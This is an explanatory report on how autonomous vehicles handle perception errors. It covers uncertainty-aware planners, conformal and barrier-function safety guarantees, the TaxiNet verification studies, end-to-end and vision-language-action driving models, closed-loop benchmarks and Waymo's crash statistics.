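These results overstate how much accounting for uncertainty helps on its own. The ordinary planner also had a worse prediction method, and nearly all its collisions happened when the other vehicle turned left. A fairer comparison is with a version of the new planner that received near-perfect positions and so underestimated its uncertainty. It collided in five of 100 runs. All the position errors in the simulation followed a bell curve, and perception never missed the other vehicle. Even 100 runs without a collision show only that the true collision rate is probably below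 3 percent.

Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, isolated the effect of uncertainty more carefully. They connected two prediction models to the same planner and ran closed-loop tests in nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded traffic. The models have nearly the same design, but one of them, HAICU, also takes in the probability that each object is a car, a pedestrian or something else. The other, Trajectron++, does not. The table includes a third method, which simply assumes that everything keeps its current speed and direction:

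| Planning eight seconds ahead | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Progress compared with a human driver | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Jerk (lower is smoother) | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Time to collision | 2.5 s | 1.2 s | 1.7 s |

Here the planner was safer, faster and smoother with HAICU than with Trajectron++, so caution did not reduce its progress. When the planner looked only three seconds ahead, it still scored better overall with HAICU (0.72 against 0.64) but made less progress (0.73 against 0.85).

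Passing on uncertainty may not explain the difference. nuPlan doesn't provide class probabilities, so HAICU had none to use in these tests, and any advantage must have come from its training. The constant-speed method had only a fixed, very small estimate of its own uncertainty, yet it made the most progress over eight seconds and came within about two standard errors of HAICU's score.

Shah and colleagues also varied how much uncertainty the planner assumed. When they cut HAICU's variance estimates to a quarter, which halves the safety margins, progress rose from 0.60 to 0.70 and the time to collision fell from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. Cutting the variance to a third gave the best overall score, which suggests that HAICU's estimates were too high, although the differences were small compared with the statistical error. Scaling Trajectron++'s uncertainty had no consistent effect on progress or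 time to collision.

### Does caution make a car useless?

The main objection to all these methods is that a car which allows for everything that might be there will block traffic, brake unnecessarily or fail to move. McAllister and colleagues concede that a planner which only minimised collisions would never leave the kerb. They add that the possible positions of other road users three to ten seconds ahead can cover the whole road.

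The RSS formula shows how much a cautious assumption can reduce traffic flow. If the car in the example assumes that the vehicle ahead could stop instantly, the last term of the formula disappears and the safe distance grows from 39 to 95 metres. A lane of five-metre cars could then carry about 1,100 an hour instead of 2,450. Other drivers would also keep moving into the gaps.

In Xu and colleagues' simulation, successful crossings took 11.9 seconds with the uncertainty-aware planner and 7.7 with the ordinary one. An extra four seconds is worth it to avoid a collision, but most crossings would have been safe anyway, and drivers queuing behind would wait longer every time. Needless hard braking is also a safety risk, as the reports of crashes involving Daimler's trucks suggest.

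Several of the planners can reduce this drawback without ignoring the danger. Nyberg and colleagues' car avoided sudden braking by slowing down early. Shah and colleagues' planner prepares a separate continuation for each way traffic might develop but commits only to the first command, so it doesn't need to find one path that is safe in every case. McAllister and colleagues propose predicting other drivers' movements together with the car's own, because people make room for a merging car. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes a system that uses simulation to estimate how much resolving an uncertainty would improve the plan, and uses extra computing time only where the improvement justifies it. For example, it could examine an unclear shape at the kerb but ignore one in a car park.

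Better estimates of uncertainty also allow smaller margins. If the estimated standard deviation of the pedestrian's position falls from 0.3 to 0.15 metres, the car can pass 35 centimetres closer at the same 1 percent risk, provided the actual errors have shrunk too.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the assumptions, because these determine which risks a car may take with other people. One assumption is B, the hardest braking the car expects from the vehicle ahead. If B is 8 metres per second squared, the car in the example may follow at 39 metres, but it could hit a vehicle that brakes at 10. Allowing for braking that hard would require another 11 metres of empty road in front of every car.

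## Can safety be guaranteed despite perception errors?

A planner that completes 100 simulated crossings without a collision may still collide on the next, so several groups have tried to prove that a vehicle will stay safe, either always or with a stated probability, despite perception errors. Nobody can write equations for every image a street might produce, or work out what a large neural network would output for each one. Each proof therefore replaces some part of perception with something simpler, and applies to a real vehicle only as far as the replacement is accurate.

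### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a safety margin for the next run. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) applied it to a four-legged robot crossing rooms full of chairs. They first ran the detector in about 400 calibration rooms where they knew the true position of every chair. They scored each room by the smallest amount the detector's boxes had to grow to cover every chair in the room.

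In the basic procedure, the engineer sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and picks the kth, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − η)⌉

Here η is the accepted probability of failure, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the robot enlarges every box by the kth score, the boxes will cover all the chairs in a new room with probability at least 1 − η.

The guarantee holds because, if the new room comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. With 99 calibration rooms and η at 10 percent, k is 90, and the new score has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90 of 100. Unlike the margins in chance constraints, this argument doesn't assume a bell curve. It also works with a poor detector, but the boxes are bigger.

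But the procedure can't support a very small η. If η is 0.1 percent and there are 99 rooms, k is 100, but there are only 99 scores. The new room has a one-in-100 chance of being worse than all the others, and the data don't limit how much worse, so the only valid margin is infinite. A finite margin requires η to be at least 1/(n + 1), so a one-in-a-million guarantee takes 999,999 representative runs. Even then, the margin equals the worst error in all those runs. If the detector once missed a pedestrian who had no other object near her, a distant box would have to grow across the street to cover her, and the car could not move.

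The calibration runs and the new run must also be exchangeable, meaning every order of their scores is equally likely. If a company calibrates its cars in Phoenix in summer and then sends them to Boston in snow, the new scores will tend to rank near the top, so the failure rate will exceed η. The company can't detect this from the Phoenix data.

Changing the planner has the same effect, and calibration can have it too. With larger boxes, the robot takes different paths and sees the chairs from angles at which the detector makes different errors. Dixit and colleagues solved this by scoring each room by the detector's worst error across a fixed set of positions, so the guarantee holds for any safe planner that uses those positions. In 100 new simulated rooms, the rate at which the robot mistook part of a chair for free space stayed below every limit they set, but it exceeded every limit when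 they calibrated on average errors instead. They also tested the robot in 30 real arrangements of chairs. However, nothing in these rooms moved, and nobody can list every position from which a car might see a busy street.

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, applied the method to cars, using 300 driving sessions from nuPlan. They measured how far the planner overestimated the car's clearance from other road users over the next four seconds. They treated each session as a single run because moments within one drive are too similar to count separately.

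At a 10 percent failure rate, guaranteeing a clearance based on a single prediction of traffic meant subtracting 1.43 metres, so a predicted gap of two metres guaranteed only 57 centimetres. Using the average of the worst predicted futures instead reduced the correction to three centimetres, largely because that prediction was already pessimistic. The share of sessions in which the car could be certified not to touch anything rose from 68.7 to 87.3 percent. Across the versions tested, the certified clearance held in 93.3 to 96.7 percent of sessions. But the method starts from a list of tracked road users, so it covers wrong predictions about people on that list, not people whom perception missed.

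### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, gives each state of a vehicle a number that is zero or positive when the state is safe. Those states form the safe set. The controller may only choose actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h is zero, it may not fall at all, so a vehicle that starts in the set stays there.

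For a car following another vehicle, h could be the distance to that vehicle minus a two-second gap. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres per second, 60 metres behind a vehicle moving at a steady 20. A two-second gap is 50 metres, so h is 10. With γ at 0.5 per second, h may fall by at most five metres per second. The distance between the vehicles is already shrinking at that rate, so the car may not accelerate.

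This calculation assumes that 60 metres is the true distance. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for error:

dh/dt − ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −γh

The controller evaluates this at the estimated state. ε is the largest possible perception error, ‖u‖ is the size of the control action, and L₁ and L₂ describe how quickly the terms of the condition change with the state. In the example, L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is zero, so if the distance could be wrong by four metres, the margin is two metres per second. The car must now brake at 1 metre per second squared, as it would if the true distance were 56 metres.

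Dean and colleagues prove that the vehicle never leaves the safe set if its perception error never exceeds ε and an action that meets the condition always exists. Unlike a conformal guarantee, this one allows no failures, but its assumptions are much stronger. The equations of motion must be right, and each image must correspond to only one state, which is not true when a pedestrian may be hidden behind a van. The bound ε must also cover the worst perception error, and no useful value does if perception misses the vehicle ahead.

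Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway that estimated its position and tilt from camera images. With the assumed maximum error, ε, set to 0.2, the robust controller kept the Segway in the safe set, while an ordinary barrier function did not. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above ε, so the proof did not strictly cover that run. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, later used a real Segway with a stereo camera.

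Larger margins cause problems of their own. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) warns that overly large robustness terms make the controls fluctuate drastically in response to tiny changes. Sometimes no available action meets the condition, for example when a car would have to brake harder than its tyres allow. Dean and colleagues describe a common workaround that lets the controller break the condition at a penalty, but then the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

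### Perception contracts and the TaxiNet study

A perception contract divides a safety proof into two parts. Engineers first prove that the controller is safe as long as the perception error stays within a stated bound. They then check the neural network against that bound, so the first proof doesn't involve the network. But if the network sometimes exceeds the bound, engineers can't use the contract to determine how dangerous the system is, as Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*.

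A table of error probabilities can answer that question. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used one to study TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the line and its heading from a camera image. The researchers ran it on 11,108 images and grouped its answers into a few categories. For heading, the results were:

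| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These probabilities and a similar table for position replace the camera and the network. The controller and the plane follow simple rules, so the chance of each next state is easy to calculate. A plane on the centreline and pointing straight should carry on. Based on the two tables, it has a 61 percent chance of doing so, a 27 percent chance of turning right and a 12 percent chance of turning left. After a needless right turn, it has a 3.7 percent chance of turning right again, which takes it past the 35-degree limit. The risk of exceeding the limit within two steps is therefore about 1 percent. A program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of all such sequences, and took less than 0.1 seconds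 to cover 30 steps.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects images TaxiNet is likely to get wrong. It accepted 82 percent of the images. Heading accuracy was 76 percent on those, compared with 70 percent on all the images, and the risk they calculated also fell.

The calculation assumes that the images represent what the camera will see in use, and it draws a new error at each step, although real errors tend to persist from one image to the next. It can also miss rare errors. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the table gives this error a probability of zero, but the true rate could be as high as one in 700. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the overall risk, but they left out errors that never appeared in the data, and the interval calculation couldn't get beyond four steps within two hours.

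Watson and colleagues showed how much the choice of images matters. They divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and found that heading accuracy was 91 percent in the first group and 54 percent in the second. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the plane would stray too far from the centreline over two stretches of 20 steps, if it had at least a 90 percent chance of starting on the line and pointing straight:

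| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Watson and colleagues did the same for a simulated model race car that uses lidar. The car's worst-case failure probability was 6.9 percent over four right turns but 33.8 percent over four left turns.

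They also prove a limit on the probability of failure during long journeys through changing conditions. If the failure probability in each stretch is at most ε, whatever the order of the stretches, the probability of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With a one-in-1,000 risk per stretch, that limit is 63 percent over 1,000 stretches.

### Verifying a car that brakes from camera images

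A more ambitious kind of proof keeps the neural network and replaces only the camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies automatic emergency braking for a stationary obstacle in the CARLA simulator. A second network, the generator, produces the images that the camera might record at each distance from the obstacle. These images are only 32 by 32 pixels.

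The researchers divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For each cell, their software first looks for a run that ends in a collision. If it finds none, it calculates limits on how the car could move, given every image the generator can produce. The cell is safe if every motion within those limits stops the car short of the obstacle. With greyscale images, the software proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464, some of which presumably start too close for any braking to help. The best earlier method had left 38 percent of the cells undecided. The new proof took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

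This complete result depends on a generator that imitates the camera badly. Its images scored 0.449 for structural similarity to the simulator's own, on a scale where identical images score 1. Akinwande and colleagues built a better generator, whose inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting. It scored 0.823 on colour images, and they have used it to settle just over 80 percent of the cells. No one has proved how closely either generator matches the simulated camera, let alone a real one.

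More accurate perception was also harder to verify. In ten hours of computing, the software verified 120 cells for a network with an average distance error of 0.38 metres, but only ten for a larger network with an error of 0.17 metres. A driving company would want the more accurate network, and its own perception software would be far larger than either.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes how to combine conformal error bounds with this kind of proof. The bounds vary with the vehicle's state because perception errors are often larger in some states than in others, and a single bound would have to be large enough for the worst state.

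### Perception errors as random processes

Control engineers have long designed systems for unreliable measurements, such as those sent over a radio link that sometimes drops out. Yan, Zhang and colleagues treat missed detections similarly in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025). In their model, one car follows another, and its perception switches at random between working normally and missing the vehicle ahead. Random noise affects the measurements in both cases. They design a controller with different settings for each case and prove that the average squared error in distance and speed stays below a fixed limit.

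That doesn't prove the car won't crash. Suppose the car should stay five metres behind the other vehicle, as in the simulations, and the typical (root-mean-square) error in that distance is one metre. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the chance of an error of five metres or more at a given moment is at most (1/5)², or 4 percent. For this limit to be one in a million, the typical error would have to be five millimetres.

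The researchers ran 500 simulations each of their controller and three common alternatives. All four worked when misses took up about 11 percent of the time and the vehicle ahead kept a constant speed. When misses took up 43 percent of the time and the vehicle ahead varied its speed, only the researchers' controller kept a stable distance, and the alternatives led to collisions.

A second paper from the same group, Yan, Zhang and colleagues' *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), adds a constant or slowly changing bias of limited size. It also sets an upper limit on a combined measure of tracking errors and control effort. In 200 simulated trials with the vehicle ahead undetected 40 percent of the time, the new controller settled at the right distance. A standard car-following model did not, and some of its runs entered the collision zone.

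The misses in both papers are much milder than real ones. A miss removes only the distance measurement, so the controller still receives the relative speed of the vehicle ahead. It can also identify a failed detection, which a real planner may be unable to do. The simulated misses are also short, averaging a quarter of a second in the first paper and about 0.03 seconds in the second. With the first paper's settings, fewer than one miss in 100,000 would last three seconds, whereas BEVFusion's miss lasted 16. The first paper also notes that it assumes known error rates, which in practice vary with weather, traffic and lighting.

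### From a 10 percent risk to one in 26,000 hours

To certify human-level safety (one severe miss in 26,000 hours), a conformal method needs at least 25,999 representative calibration runs of an hour each. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets a company might have collected. To be 95 percent confident that it holds for the set it did collect, the company needs about 78,000 hours, as many as for a direct test. It may also have to repeat the calibration for a new city or an altered planner.

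The published guarantees fall far short of that level. Even if Chang and Ahmed had used all 300 sessions for calibration, they could not have certified a failure probability below one in 301. If a car issued a new certificate every four seconds at their 10 percent level, up to 90 an hour could overstate its clearance. Most of those errors would be harmless, such as a clearance of 80 centimetres instead of the certified metre. TaxiNet's 3 percent risk over 40 steps in good light is also far too high for an aircraft.

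Barrier functions and the braking proof allow no failures, but they assume either that perception error never exceeds a bound or that a generator covers every image the camera could record. To use such a proof on the road, a company would have to show that its assumptions fail less than once in 26,000 hours, which takes as much driving as testing perception directly.

The methods are more useful for designing a car than for certifying one. The barrier condition gives the largest perception error the controller can tolerate in each state, so engineers can see where they need more training images. Watson and colleagues identified dark taxiways and left turns as the conditions to fix first. The braking proof revealed thousands of combinations of speed and distance from which the simulated car can hit the obstacle. A guarantee with a 10 percent failure rate can also help on the road if it is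 one safeguard among several. With Chang and Ahmed's more pessimistic predictions, about 13 percent of sessions got no certificate that the car would avoid contact, and in those cases a car could slow down or choose another path.

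## Do end-to-end driving models remove the problem?

Run-time monitors, cautious planners and safety proofs mostly work on a description of the road that the perception system produces for the planner. An end-to-end driving model may contain no such description. It is a neural network, trained as a whole, that takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory or steering and acceleration commands.

### What joint training changes

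In the classical design, engineers train the detector to match boxes that annotators drew. End-to-end training starts from the error in the final trajectory, usually how far it differs from what a human driver did. Backpropagation calculates how much each parameter in the network contributed to that error, and training adjusts all of them, including those that first process the image. Suppose a recorded driver slowed on seeing a pedestrian's shoulder and leg beside a parked van, but the model planned to keep its speed. Training strengthens whatever response to those pixels would have made the model slow down, whether or not any part of the network represents a pedestrian.

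Many end-to-end designs keep part of the explicit scene description used in older systems. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) contrasts models that map an image directly to an action with hybrids that also learn to detect objects, estimate depth or predict which space will be occupied. The training loss for these hybrids adds the errors on the extra tasks to the trajectory error. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida distinguishes "monolithic" models from "modular" ones, which still have smaller networks for perception and planning, trained together.

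### What a list of objects loses, and what it offers

In a February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, argued for a single network on the grounds that a modular system can't pass on every detail of the raw measurements or how uncertain they are. He showed a Tesla waiting for chickens to cross a road. Their leg movements indicated that they meant to cross, and a modular system would have needed a chicken-leg detector to use that cue. An end-to-end model also doesn't need a cut-off that removes faint shapes at the kerb from the planner's input.

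The other advantage of end-to-end training is that it scores the driving itself. This avoids the mismatch QCraft saw when its detector kept gaining benchmark points after its effect on the planner had stopped improving. But the score usually measures how closely the driving resembles human driving on average, so a rare fatal miss barely changes it. Elluswamy also warned that a network can learn false correlations, since it has to reduce roughly two billion pieces of input to two numbers, for steering and acceleration.

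Glare, fog and hidden pedestrians affect an end-to-end model too, and its errors are harder to trace. After the Tempe crash, investigators could read from the log how Uber's software had classified Elaine Herzberg at each moment and where it predicted she would go, which led to a specific repair. A purely end-to-end car would have given them only the sensor data and a planned trajectory that did not slow the car. They could not have told directly whether the network had failed to detect her, predicted that she would stop or underestimated the danger.

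Without reported objects, engineers also can't calculate recall or set a bound in metres on the error for a barrier function. A company can't multiply the failure rates of separate channels if one network mixes all the sensors.

### Near-human scores and failed turns

NAVSIM, the main open-loop benchmark, gives a model one recorded moment and scores its plan for the next four seconds. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) sets out the formula for the current score, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score:

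EPDMS = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

The first four terms penalise collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving the wrong way and running red lights. If any of these is zero, the whole score is zero. The terms in brackets cover time to collision, progress, lane keeping and two kinds of comfort. A plan that is perfect except for a progress term of 0.8 scores 94 out of 100.

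The best models score almost as well as people. On the first version of the score, the model DrivoR reaches 93.7 and the recorded human drivers reach 94.6. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) calls the standard test for that version largely saturated.

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested whether such models can make an ordinary turn when they have to live with their own mistakes. They took 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings:

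| Driver | NAVSIM score (EPDMS) | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

On NAVSIM's own turns, 86 to 95 percent of these four models' plans succeeded under a stricter rule. But NAVSIM tests a model only at or near positions a human driver reached. In a closed loop, a small error puts the car somewhere the training data doesn't cover, and the next plan may be worse.

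Most failed turns involved no other vehicle. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by four degrees at the entry to the junction, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they passed without the rotation. Shifting the car sideways by five centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. Correcting each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than two degrees, fixed 36 of 71 failed turns.

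The experiment traces the failure to the car's heading, but it doesn't show whether the network misjudged the car's angle to the road, which would be a perception error, or judged it correctly and steered badly. Gao and colleagues still reduced such failures by retraining 5 percent of the parameters of a lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, partly on situations the model had driven itself into. Its pass rate on AlpaSim rose from 19 to 76 percent.

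The most widely used closed-loop benchmark, Bench2Drive, has 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains the benchmark's two main measures. The success rate is the share of routes a model completes in time without a traffic violation. The driving score averages how much of each route the model completes, with deductions for violations, so a model can score well while breaking rules on many routes.

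*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving score of 89.7 and a success rate of 75.5 percent for the end-to-end model AutoMoT, so it failed about one route in four. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports a success rate of 16.4 percent for UniAD, an earlier and influential model.

Huang and colleagues then left AutoMoT unchanged and added software around it that tracks objects, takes over speed or steering for some manoeuvres, and checks the final command. The success rate rose to 92.7 percent, about the same as that of an expert program given the true state of the scene. Restoring an explicit description of the road may explain part of the gain, but the added driving skills and controllers contributed too. They had also refined the software on these routes. On Longest6, a benchmark they did not use during development, the driving score rose from 25 to only 52.

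Closed-loop scores also have flaws. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's separate comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. The correlation between the score and time spent stationary was 0.97 across eight models.

### Hiding a hazard from the cameras

In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) measured something like a missed detection in a model that reports no objects. They selected 691 nuScenes scenes with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist in the car's path. In each scene, they covered about a third of the front camera's image with a dark blur, like dirt on the lens, once over the hazard and once at the same height on the opposite side of the image. Both versions degrade the image equally, so the difference in results shows the effect of hiding the hazard.

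AutoVLA's five-second plans hit a road user in 16.1 percent of scenes with clean images, 16.9 percent with a blur away from the hazard and 20.9 percent with the blur over the hazard. The blur over the hazard hid a third of the road, but the model did not slow down. In 36 of the 39 scenes where only the blurred version collided, the plan went farther than it did with clean images, by 5.4 metres on average.

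Another model, Qwen-Drive, did slow down when the blur covered the hazard, and its collision rate in daylight hardly changed. Simulated fog, which removes contrast across the whole image instead of hiding one region, raised that rate from 2.4 to about 11 percent. A later test on other scenes found no significant effect of fog on either model, so the increase may depend on the scenes.

Earlier frames without glare helped AutoVLA avoid collisions. Strong glare over the hazard raised its collision rate to 20.9 percent when it covered all four input frames, but only to 16.6 percent when it covered just the last one. In both cases, the car followed its plan without correction and other road users followed their recorded paths. A real car would replan many times in five seconds, but its lens would still be dirty.

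Coarser tests can be misleading. *Bridging Past and Future* reports that replacing every camera image with a blank one raised its model's planned collision rate on nuScenes twentyfold, from 0.09 to 1.83 percent. Yet about 98 percent of the plans made without images avoided a collision, probably because most of the recorded scenes are easy to drive.

### Models that explain themselves

A vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a model trained on images and text, and can generate a sentence about the scene before it produces a trajectory. A sentence such as "stopping for a pedestrian" seems to restore the readable record of what the car perceived, which engineers lose with end-to-end training.

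*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reasoning that four vision-language-action models write, including AutoVLA, affects how they drive. In the first experiment, the researchers kept the images the same and edited the text, for example by replacing a decision to stop for a pedestrian at a crosswalk with a statement that the way was clear. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, since any change of words can shift the output a little. The remaining change in the trajectory was small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras. In the second experiment, they erased the object named in the text from the images and reran the model. They concluded from both experiments that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving.

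This makes a wrong sentence less likely to steer the car into someone, but it also makes the text poor evidence of what the network perceived. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which used about 100,000 driving scenarios, describes a possible remedy in which a model is rewarded during training for reasoning that matches its actions. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) instead proposes a monitor that compares the text with the trajectory while the car drives. A mismatch would be a useful warning, but when the model overlooks a pedestrian altogether, the text and the trajectory can still agree because neither accounts for her.

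### What Waymo, Tesla and XPENG run

Waymo trains its system end to end but still represents objects explicitly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that combines camera, lidar and radar data to produce both objects and embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning. A second component, a vision-language model, handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' movements and generates the car's trajectory. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues from this description that Waymo's and Tesla's designs are closer than the companies' public dispute suggests.

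The clearest difference is a separate onboard layer that, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a backstop if one risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo.

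Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but neither of its posts says whether the layer has its own perception. The 2025 post says the decoder also generates signals for validating trajectories. If the layer checks for collisions only with objects from the same fused component, both the driver and the layer could miss a pedestrian who is missing from that component's output.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is one large network that takes in camera video, navigation, the car's motion and sound, and outputs the next action. In a second talk under the same title, in June 2026, Elluswamy said the network can also output vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries, a three-dimensional reconstruction and text, which engineers use to see why it chose an action. He had said in February that the car need not produce all of this while driving. Each car has two chips that run copies of the network and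 cross-check each other. This protects against a broken chip, but because the copies have the same training, they will tend to overlook the same pedestrian.

Elluswamy said Tesla relies on the extra outputs and a simulator to check that such a system works. The simulator is a second network that generates what the cameras would record after each action, so Tesla can replay an old failure with new software. Tesla trains both networks on the same data, so a hazard missing from that data may also be missing from the test. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page, which still lists 48 networks, object detection and separate planning algorithms, seems to be out of date.

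The Chinese carmaker XPENG (2026) announced in March that its VLA 2.0 model goes straight from vision to action, without the language step used in earlier vision-language-action (VLA) models. According to Lei Tech, an August update added a memory of the preceding 30 seconds, which could help with a pedestrian who has just walked behind a van. XPENG's announcement mentions no separate check on the model's plans, but it states that VLA 2.0 remains a supervised system, so the driver has to watch for mistakes in customers' cars.

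### What to count instead of misses

A hybrid model outputs a list of detected objects but plans its trajectory from embeddings. Engineers can measure how many objects the list misses, but that rate doesn't determine how the car drives. The car may brake for someone missing from the list or ignore someone on it. Even in a system with an explicit detector, detection quality can be a poor predictor of failure. In lidar tests on a physical vehicle, *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) found that badly degraded detection was neither necessary nor sufficient for the system to fail. A purely end-to-end model outputs no list of objects, so a rate of misses per object can't be defined for it.

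Oboril and colleagues' definition of a safety-relevant error applies better to end-to-end models, because it depends on the car's decision. Engineers can use annotated recordings or a better sensor to find out afterwards where the hazards were, then count how often the model's plan failed to brake or swerve for one. This rate of missed responses, measured per hour and separately for night, fog and glare, could replace the perception error rate. It includes planning errors, so it is less useful for finding the faulty part, but planning errors endanger a person in the road as much as perception errors do.

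Counting only collisions would make testing take much longer. In Oboril and colleagues' motorway model, showing human-level safety would take 390,000 hours without a severe collision, about five times the 78,000 hours required without a severe miss. Counting missed responses would still save most of that time, provided someone can reliably identify the hazards the car should have responded to.

If a car has a separate trajectory check, its safety depends on how often the learned driver proposes a dangerous plan and what share of those plans the check misses. If the driver proposes one every 1,000 hours and the check misses 1% of them, the car carries out a dangerous plan every 100,000 hours. But if half of the dangerous plans come from perception errors that the check shares, the check stops none of that half, and the car carries out a dangerous plan about every 2,000 hours.

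## What do driverless fleets show about perception on the road?

Companies rarely publish their cars' recordings, which are needed to count how often a driverless car fails to respond to a hazard. Crashes are easier to count because NHTSA requires US operators of driverless cars to report every known crash that causes injury or damage, however slight. Waymo publishes its mileage alongside its crash reports.

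By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly two-thirds of them in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Per million miles, they had 0.01 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 0.21 on the same streets, which makes its cars' rate 95 percent lower. For crashes with any reported injury, its cars' rate was 0.67 and the estimate for human drivers was 3.77, a reduction of 82 percent. Both comparisons include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

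### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human benchmark starts from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the service used. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so Waymo weights each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there. The benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco but only 0.10 in Phoenix.

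Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, both cars are counted in the human data, but when a Waymo collides with a human driver, only the Waymo is counted in Waymo's data. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the 1.9 figure would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

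NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of crashes with injuries are never reported to the police, and Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for them. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to 74 percent. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious crashes, so the 95 percent figure doesn't depend on it.

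The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data don't count such uninvolved vehicles either. If a Waymo brakes for no reason and a driver swerves around it into a wall, that crash doesn't count. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

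Some critics object that outsiders can't check such statistics. In a June 2026 letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complain that NHTSA doesn't require companies to report their mileage or fleet size, or to have their safety claims independently verified. The letter is mainly about Tesla, but the same rules apply to Waymo. According to the letter, NHTSA describes its crash reporting as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies. Waymo does publish its mileage and a list of its crashes with their federal report numbers, so anyone can redo the calculation, though they still have to trust Waymo's mileage figures.

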